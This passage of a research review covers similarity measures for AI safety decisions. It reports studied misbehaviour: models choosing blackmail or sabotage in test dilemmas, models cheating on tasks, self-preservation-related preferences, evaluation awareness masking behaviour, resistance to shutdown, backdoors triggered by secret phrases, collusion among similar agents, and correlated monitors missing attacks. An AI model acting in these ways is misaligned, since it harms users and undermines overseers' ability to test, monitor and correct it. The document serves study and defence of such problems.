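Reward distances have the same weakness. Gleave and colleagues showed this with Mirage, a reward function they designed for their maze. Mirage matches the true reward almost everywhere, but it gives a higher reward near one spot on the far side of the wall than at the goal. They calculated its EPIC distance from the true reward using transitions from an agent that moved at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

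| Reward function | Distance, random agent | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True score of agents trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked better than the regression reward when the comparison used transitions from only the random agent or only the expert. The random agent rarely reached the spot, and the expert had no reason to go there. The mixture of the two revealed the problem because it often got around the wall and then wandered off the direct path.

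Gleave and colleagues built Mirage to fool the measures, but they also found a case they hadn't designed. The two adversarial methods that did badly in their maze each train an agent alongside the reward function. Those agents scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Only new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward functions did badly. The learned rewards were apparently reasonable for the steps the first agents took and unreliable elsewhere.

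### The task around the question

The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models had remained stable under translation, rewording and the addition of unrelated text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues changed the task instead. They asked five language models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made over 1.2 million choices in total.

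In one experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, such as saving a life in a particular region, receiving money or preventing an AI from being shut down. The researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each task. The overall rankings hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But this average includes many easy comparisons, such as one between a nuclear war and a small gift of money. On average, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Among outcomes about human lives, the correlation between the two least similar tasks averaged 0.71, and for the Qwen model it was 0.42.

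Strength of preference changed more. If one outcome has twice the utility of another, with both measured relative to no change, the exchange rate between them is 2. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. The rates for some pairs varied more than twentyfold, but a ratio becomes unstable when one utility is close to zero, so the median is more reliable.

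When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings. A comparison with another model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about self-preservation depending on which task the tester chose.

In the other experiment, Llama-3.3-70B chose which of two countries was, for example, cooler or more democratic. Its choices differed significantly between tasks in 22 of 60 tests. Rewording the question made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests, and changing the temperature did in 8 of 150. So checking several wordings, the usual precaution, would have missed most of the variation.

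Comparing two models on the same task removes some of this variation, because models partly shift together. All five models favoured Global South countries more in the video script than they did on average, and Global North countries more when there was no task. But some models were more sensitive to the task than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6's country preferences changed significantly in 33 of 60 tests and Llama-3.1-8B's in 15, so the distance between two such models can depend on the task. Leaving the task out doesn't avoid the problem, because the version without a task was the second most unusual of the five versions in the utility experiment, after the Reddit post.

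Trhlik and colleagues didn't determine whether a task changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants to read. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting what a model will write, but it does for judging whether two models would pursue the same ends, because models with the same preferences could make different guesses about what their users want to read.

### Training on the test

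Developers can also make a test less informative by training on inputs that resemble it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits.

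They then trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. In these conversations the model has no goal of its own and no chance to act. This training worked as well as the earlier training on the original test, with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did better on a broader alignment assessment.

The two trained models would look almost the same to a developer who compared them only on the fictional dilemmas. More questions of the same kind would make the result more precise without revealing the difference. Released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

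Small details of a test can also change how a model behaves. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, which includes plenty of fiction about dangerous AI.

### When systems recognise a test

A test set can miss a difference even if it contains realistic copies of every situation that matters, because the systems may notice that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

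Such awareness can make two different systems look alike. Suppose both behave in the same careful way, $t$, when they believe they are in a test, and otherwise follow different policies, $u_1$ and $u_2$. If each acts on that belief in a share $q$ of the test cases, the total variation between them is

$$\text{TV}\left(qt+(1-q)u_1,\;qt+(1-q)u_2\right)=(1-q)\,\text{TV}(u_1,u_2).$$

With $q$ at 0.96, two systems that never do the same thing in ordinary use would have a distance of only 0.04 in the test. Adding test cases would not help if the systems detected those too. Comparing activations doesn't automatically solve the problem, because the activations also come from systems that treat the input as a test.

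AISI's 96% is not an estimate of $q$, since a model can suspect a test and behave as usual. Anthropic has inspected models' internal activations to try to measure the cases in which suspicion affects a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 met Anthropic's threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic says little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

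Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. Two models with the same values could therefore get different scores because only one guessed the purpose of the test, and treating that as a difference in values would be a false alarm.

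*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a forum user's small experiment that fits this account. The experimenter gave models a task they could complete by cheating, and added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
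| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, Fable 5.2 is 7 percentage points from a model that never cheats, instead of 34, but its distance from Fable 5.1 doubles from 23 points to 46. Awareness makes systems look alike only if they respond to it in the same way. These results come from a single environment, and the experimenter calls them very tentative.

Testers can look for this effect by varying what the systems believe about the test, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader. They can also compare systems on records of real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluations and production. Dangerous situations are rare in real use, though, so a sample of these records may contain none of the inputs on which two systems differ most.

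## Choosing what to ignore for a given safety use

The right measure depends on what a team will do with the score. If a team plans to skip a test because two systems look alike, it needs a measure that ignores no difference the test would have found. If it plans to pair two systems because they look different, the danger is that the measure counts differences that don't matter.

### Optimising a learned reward

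Suppose a team has learned a reward function from human feedback and wants to know whether an agent trained on it will behave as intended. If training simply maximises reward in a known environment, only the ranking of policies matters, so the team can ignore differences due to shaping, positive scaling and successor redistribution. STARC ignores exactly these differences, and two bounds relate its distance to lost return.

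Changing the conditions reduces what the team can ignore. If training includes a KL penalty of fixed strength, scale affects the result, so the team should also compare the sizes of the two canonicalised rewards. If the transition probabilities might change, successor redistribution matters too. A team that can list the likely environments can compute a STARC distance in each and use the largest. Otherwise, EPIC is the better choice. Skalse and colleagues extended its regret bound from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. Whenever $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

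$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\cdot\lVert R_1\rVert_2\cdot D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2),$$

and the same constant $U$ works for all transition probabilities and starting states. Large rewards for events that never happen can still make the bound uninformative.

Missing a difference is worse here than raising a false alarm, because training steers the agent towards whatever the learned reward overrates. After a false alarm, the team just has to do another round of labelling. The comparison should therefore include transitions that a trained agent might seek out, even if they are rare in the existing data.

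### Carrying a safety finding to a similar system

Testers who find that an agent lets people shut it down would like to assume the same of similar agents, or of the same agent in a slightly different setting. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) worked out when that assumption is justified. They focus on shutdown because an agent that seeks power will nearly always avoid it. In their model, some states are safe, such as being switched off, and an agent that enters a safe state can't leave.

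They first consider agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. To compare two settings, they use a version of the bisimulation distance described earlier, $d(s,t)$, between a state $s$ of one setting and a state $t$ of the other. Two weights that add up to 1 determine how much immediate rewards and later events count. The distance between the settings is then

$$d_H=\max\left\{\max_{s}\min_{t}d(s,t),\;\max_{t}\min_{s}d(s,t)\right\}.$$

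The measure matches each state with its closest counterpart in the other setting, and the worst match gives the distance. It ignores the names and number of states, so splitting one state into two that behave identically leaves the distance at zero.

Suppose that in the original setting every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal reaches a safe state in at most $N$ steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that there is some $\delta$ such that, in any setting closer than $\delta$ to the original, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal takes at most $N+1$ steps. The result also requires that no unsafe state in the new setting lie within $\sqrt\delta$ of a safe one.

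Without that condition the theorem is false. In one counterexample, a state looks like shutdown, except that the agent can choose an action with a reward of 0.001 and a 0.1% chance per step of becoming active again. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, this state is at most about 0.01 from real shutdown. If every transition to shutdown is redirected to this state, the new setting is still very close to the original, but the agent never shuts down. It stays inactive for 1,000 steps on average and then resumes acting. If $\delta$ were 0.01, the extra condition would rule this out, because no unsafe state could then be within 0.1 of a safe one.

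Each setting includes a reward function, so the theorem also covers two agents in the same environment with slightly different goals, as long as each is nearly optimal for its own goals. But the distance does not ignore reward shaping or scale, so it can give a false alarm by placing two agents far apart even when they rank policies the same way.

Gunter and colleagues' other case is a fixed policy, such as a language model, whose reward function nobody needs to know. A state is the model's internal embedding of its input, plus facts about the world that the model can't see, and an action is a token. Safety is now the probability of eventually shutting down. The distance adds up how far the embeddings move and how much the transition probabilities change, with embeddings counting more if the model's output is sensitive to them. For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by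 less than the distance times

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|,$$

where $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach safety.

For an agent with one working state and one safe state, $\lambda$ is the chance of carrying on for another step. If the agent shuts down with probability 10% at each step, the factor is $10\times11=110$, so a change of size 0.001 causes a loss of at most 11 percentage points. If that probability is 1%, the factor is 10,100 and the same change gives no useful limit. The finding therefore carries over more reliably for agents that shut down promptly.

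The guarantees have serious limits. The allowed changes may be too small to include any real difference between testing and deployment. An agent that resists shutdown for a while and gives in later would also count as safe under both definitions. Gunter and colleagues also expect more capable models to place test inputs and real inputs further apart in their embeddings, because they are better at distinguishing them. That would weaken the guarantee, although testers could at least measure the gap.

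The first theorem also assumes that someone knows what reward the agent optimises. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead assume that the agent has learned one of the goals that fit its training rewards. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that it will probably avoid shutdown when a new situation offers the choice. The two results are compatible. Small changes to a known goal can preserve willingness to shut down, but good behaviour in training doesn't show that the agent's goal is one of the safe ones.

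For language models, a more practical approach is to compare the two systems' behaviour separately in each kind of situation that is relevant to the finding, including states that only resemble shutdown. Hiding a difference is again the more serious error, because the comparison is meant to avoid repeating the tests.

### Detecting drift between versions of one model

Successive versions of one model share their neurons, so ignoring rotation has no benefit and can hide changes such as the earlier swap between the neurons that detect harmful requests and those that detect recipes.

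Subtracting the activations directly avoids this. If $x_j$ and $y_j$ are neuron $j$'s activations in the old and new versions for the same input, a simple score is

$$\Delta_j^2=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,(y_j-x_j)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(x_j)}.$$

If half the test prompts are harmful requests and half are about recipes, and each neuron has an activation of 1 on its own topic and 0 otherwise, the swap gives both neurons a score of 4. Unrelated activations with the same mean and variance would score 2. Unlike CKA, the score also rises when the same vector is added to the activations for every input.

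Dividing by the variance makes directions with little variance count as much as those with a lot. A direction that holds 1% of the variance can be spread thinly over thousands of neurons, where scores for individual neurons can miss it, so the team should also compute the score along the old version's principal components. Deleting a component gives it a score of 1, however little variance it held. The variance used as the divisor needs a minimum value, or a neuron that almost never varies would dominate the results.

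This measure will often react to harmless updates, because almost any training changes activations. It also fails if the new version is a separate network, for example one trained to imitate the old one, or if someone has reordered the neurons. A false alarm does little harm if it only prompts a closer look. But if one update in 100 is dangerous and 5% of harmless ones raise an alarm, the team will see about five false alarms for every real one and may start ignoring the alarms.

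### Choosing overseers with different errors

When a developer uses several models to monitor another model's work, similarity between the monitors is a weakness. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.21, about 2.9% of attacks get past both ($0.01+0.21\times0.1\times0.9$).

That correlation comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured it as the average between pairs of judges in a panel of ten language models. They conclude that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for averages of correlated measurements agrees:

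$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times0.21}\approx3.5.$$

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers, so using judges from several companies is not enough to make them independent. In up to 28% of comparisons, an analysis that ignored shared errors found one system significantly better than another, but a corrected analysis did not.

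Adding overseers can even make oversight worse. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge outperformed a panel of highly correlated judges, because majority voting diluted the best judge's vote with redundant votes from weaker ones.

The measure should count errors that fall on the same cases and ignore agreement on correct answers, as CAPA does. Goel and colleagues show that CAPA runs from −1 to 1. A negative score means that two models overlap less than independent models with the same accuracy would, which is ideal for an overseer. A safety team should compute it on cases where a mistake would be dangerous, because two monitors that make different mistakes about politeness could still make the same mistakes about sabotage. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples both to find shared errors and to choose the voting method.

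When a team is choosing two monitors to use together, counting an irrelevant difference is a worse error than missing a real one. A team that treats two monitors as different because they have different architectures or writing styles may rely on a second opinion that adds almost nothing. If the measure misses a real difference in their errors, the team only passes over a good pair.

### Predicting cooperation

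Two agents may also use a similarity score themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here is a version with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, imagine that two people each write a policy to play the game for them, and that each policy sees a single number for how different the two policies are. Suppose each policy consists of a threshold $\theta$ and cooperates only if the number is at most $\theta$. The number player $i$'s policy sees is

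$$|\theta_1-\theta_2|+Z_i,$$

where $Z_i$ is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. The table shows what happens if player 1 lowers its threshold while player 2 keeps a threshold of 1.

| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
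| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Player 1 gains by defecting more often, but this also makes its policy less similar to player 2's, and it loses more from the reduced cooperation than it gains from defecting. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help either, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

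The choice of measure affects which outcomes can be equilibria. If the measure always gives the same number, the game has only its ordinary equilibria. But for any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a difference measure that makes that outcome an equilibrium. This includes unfair outcomes, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates two thirds of the time. The measure that supports such an outcome can rate two different policies as identical and two exact copies as different. The best equilibrium in games like this one gives both players the same payoff if copies always get the lowest difference scores, the measure treats both players symmetrically, and a player can always appear as different as possible while acting as it likes.

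In a more complex version of the game, neural networks did not learn to cooperate on their own in any of 26 runs. When the researchers first trained them to do well against both copies of themselves and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation.

Language models respond to such scores without special training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level because it tended to treat the other player's choice as something it couldn't influence. Two copies of such a model don't cooperate, even though they are as similar as two agents can be.

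Kundu and colleagues also explain why a threshold makes sense. Suppose an agent believes that if it switches from cooperation to defection, the other agent will do the same with probability $b$. In the game above, switching has an expected payoff of $b\times1+(1-b)\times4=4-3b$, compared with 3 for continuing to cooperate, so defecting is worse if $b$ is above 1/3. In their own game, where the reward for cooperation is lower, the threshold is 1/2.

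For this use, the score should reflect how the agents act in the decision at hand, including how they respond to the score itself. It can ignore writing style and factual knowledge. Most of the models Kundu and colleagues tested didn't distinguish relevant similarities from irrelevant ones. They behaved much the same whether they were told a score came from a benchmark of moral choices or one of everyday interests. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even cooperated based on scores from random coin tosses.

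However, the results depended heavily on which benchmark was used to calculate similarity, because some benchmarks gave higher scores than others. When the researchers used answers to a very hard exam, the models almost always defected. When they used moral questions or personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation.

In the game above, a player who wrongly treats a cooperative partner as different loses 2 points (scoring 1 instead of 3), while a player who wrongly trusts a defector loses 1 (scoring 0 instead of 1). Other payoffs could reverse which error is worse. A safety team may care about the opposite risk, that similar agents will collude against their users, which Kundu and colleagues also warn about. For that team, too, a false alarm is the worse error, because irrelevant differences may make agents seem unlikely to collude.

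### The five uses compared

| Use | What must count | What the measure may ignore | Suitable measure | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising a learned reward, known environment | Changes to the ranking of policies | Shaping, successor redistribution, and scale unless training is regularised | STARC | Hidden difference |
| The same, unknown environment | Also rewards for each possible next state | Shaping, and scale unless training is regularised | Largest STARC distance over listed environments, otherwise EPIC | Hidden difference |
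| Carrying over a safety finding | Anything that affects the finding, especially states that resemble safe ones | Names and number of states, irrelevant skills | Bisimulation distance with a check for look-alike states, or behaviour by group | Hidden difference |
| Detecting drift between versions | Changes to neurons, averages and small directions | Changes typical of harmless updates | Direct comparison of activations, without rotation | Hidden difference, if alarms lead only to further tests |
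| Choosing overseers | Errors on the same dangerous cases | Shared correct answers, style, architecture | CAPA or error correlation on those cases | False alarm |
| Predicting cooperation | Choices in the relevant dilemma and responses to similarity | Knowledge and style | Agreement in that dilemma, confirmed by actual play | Depends on payoffs; false alarm if the worry is collusion |

### Testing a measure before using it

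To check whether a measure suits its purpose before relying on it, a team can write down the decision that depends on the score and list the differences that wouldn't change that decision. The team can then collect pairs of systems that differ only in those ways, and other pairs whose differences would change the decision. A good measure gives low distances to the first group and high distances to the second. This is a version of Ding and colleagues' test for representation measures, with the team's own decision as the standard.

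Suppose a company has fine-tuned a customer-service assistant to write shorter answers and wants to know whether the old version's safety tests still apply. It can ignore differences in wording, length and greetings, but not differences in whether the assistant fulfils harmful requests or changes a customer's account without asking.

To get equivalent pairs, the company can pair the old version with itself and with several versions trained for brevity that have each passed the full safety tests. The full tests are necessary because versions that look interchangeable may behave differently. In one set of models that Ding and colleagues used, models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning had accuracies from 0 to nearly 60% on a set of unusual sentences.

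To get pairs that differ, the company can plant faults. Ding and colleagues call this kind of check a counter-audit, and suggest models with built-in backdoors as one way to test auditors' tools. The table shows what to expect from three measures if the prompts include both ordinary and harmful requests. The activations come from the layer where the company made the change.

| New version | Should the measure react? | CKA with the old version | Direct comparison of activations | Change in harmful requests fulfilled |
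|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | no | 1 | 0 | only sampling noise |
| Shorter answers, safety tests passed | no | usually below 1 | some change | little or none |
| Same vector added for every input, making it more compliant | yes | 1 | large | rises |
| Harmful-request and recipe neurons swapped | yes | 1 | large | rises |
| Direction holding 1% of the variance deleted, used for refusals | yes | 0.9998 | large along that direction | rises |
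| Fulfils harmful requests only after a secret phrase | yes | may look harmless | may look harmless | none without the phrase |

CKA is a poor choice here because it gives the harmless update a worse score than three dangerous changes. A measure that compared exact wording would also fail because it would show a difference even between two runs of the same version.

The company can set the alarm threshold for direct comparison at a level that 95% of the equivalent pairs stay below, then count how many planted faults exceed it. Even if all 20 do, the company can be 95% confident only that the measure misses fewer than about 14% of faults like those it planted. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of faults. If the planted faults vary in severity, the company can also check whether worse ones get higher scores.

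Ding and colleagues recommend using the best-performing model as the reference for every comparison, because a poor model may be closer to good models than to other poor models that fail in different ways. For the assistant, the reference should be the version with the strongest safety results.

### Combining measures

None of the three measures reliably detects the secret phrase, but together they detect the other faults well. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 (Theorem 4.1) that combining two data sources for reward learning leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone, if each source distinguishes some reward functions that the other does not.

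Likewise, two similarity measures used together fail to distinguish two systems only if each measure alone fails to distinguish them. In the first worked example, ranking the three outcomes couldn't distinguish system 1, with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, from system 4, with 1, 0.4 and 0. Sorting the utilities couldn't distinguish system 1 from system 2, with 1, 0 and 0.6. Together, the ranking and the sorted utilities determine each outcome's utility exactly.

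Skalse and colleagues give an example with reward functions. Shaping changes the values of actions, written $Q$, but successor redistribution doesn't. Redistribution changes the returns of complete runs, but some kinds of shaping don't. If every state is reachable, $Q$ and these returns together determine all rewards except those for impossible transitions.

Combining measures only helps if they have different weaknesses. CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA all ignore rotation and added constants, so using all three would still miss the swapped neurons. Skalse and colleagues found that most sources of reward data have similar ambiguities in a single environment, and suggested combining data from several environments. For the assistant, new prompts might help more than another measure.

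A team should also keep the scores separate and investigate if any one of them shows a large difference, because averaging them could let a perfect CKA score offset a large change in behaviour. Checking each score separately does produce more false alarms. If each measure independently raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless updates, at least one of two measures will do so for nearly 10% of them, and at least one of five for 23%.

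### Would one general-purpose measure be enough?

A single standard measure would make results easier to compare and prevent a developer from trying several measures and reporting the most reassuring one. Ding and colleagues have a similar worry about research on representations.

The best candidate for such a standard is STARC, because any other distance that is both sound and complete can differ from it only by constant factors. To see why, let $w$ be the worst possible loss relative to the range of returns. Soundness means that $w\le U d$ and completeness that $w\ge L d$, so

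$$\frac{w}{U}\le d\le\frac{w}{L}.$$

Every such distance is therefore tied to the same quantity. Skalse and colleagues call this essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between reward functions. That seems right for worst-case regret in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions.

Constant factors can still matter in practice. If one distance is always between half and twice another, the first could rate two pairs at 0.3 and 0.4 while the second rates them at 0.6 and 0.2, reversing their order. In Skalse and colleagues' experiments, changing only the norm raised a STARC distance's correlation with regret from 0.856 to 0.873.

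The theorem also doesn't show that worst-case regret is the right quantity for every purpose. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of regret as fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. They leave settings with several agents to future work, so STARC doesn't address cooperation. No one can apply it directly to a language model whose reward function is unknown, either.

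No single similarity measure can serve every use, because some uses require different distances between the same two reward functions. For example, if one reward function is ten times another, the distance should be zero for predicting the ranking of policies, but not for predicting the result of training with a fixed KL penalty.

A general-purpose measure can still be a useful default for early screening, when a team has no test pairs yet. Among representation measures, Procrustes distance is a reasonable choice because it did consistently well in Ding and colleagues' tests. A team can use different measures for different purposes and still prevent cherry-picking by publishing its intended use, test pairs, measures and thresholds before it compares the systems it cares about.
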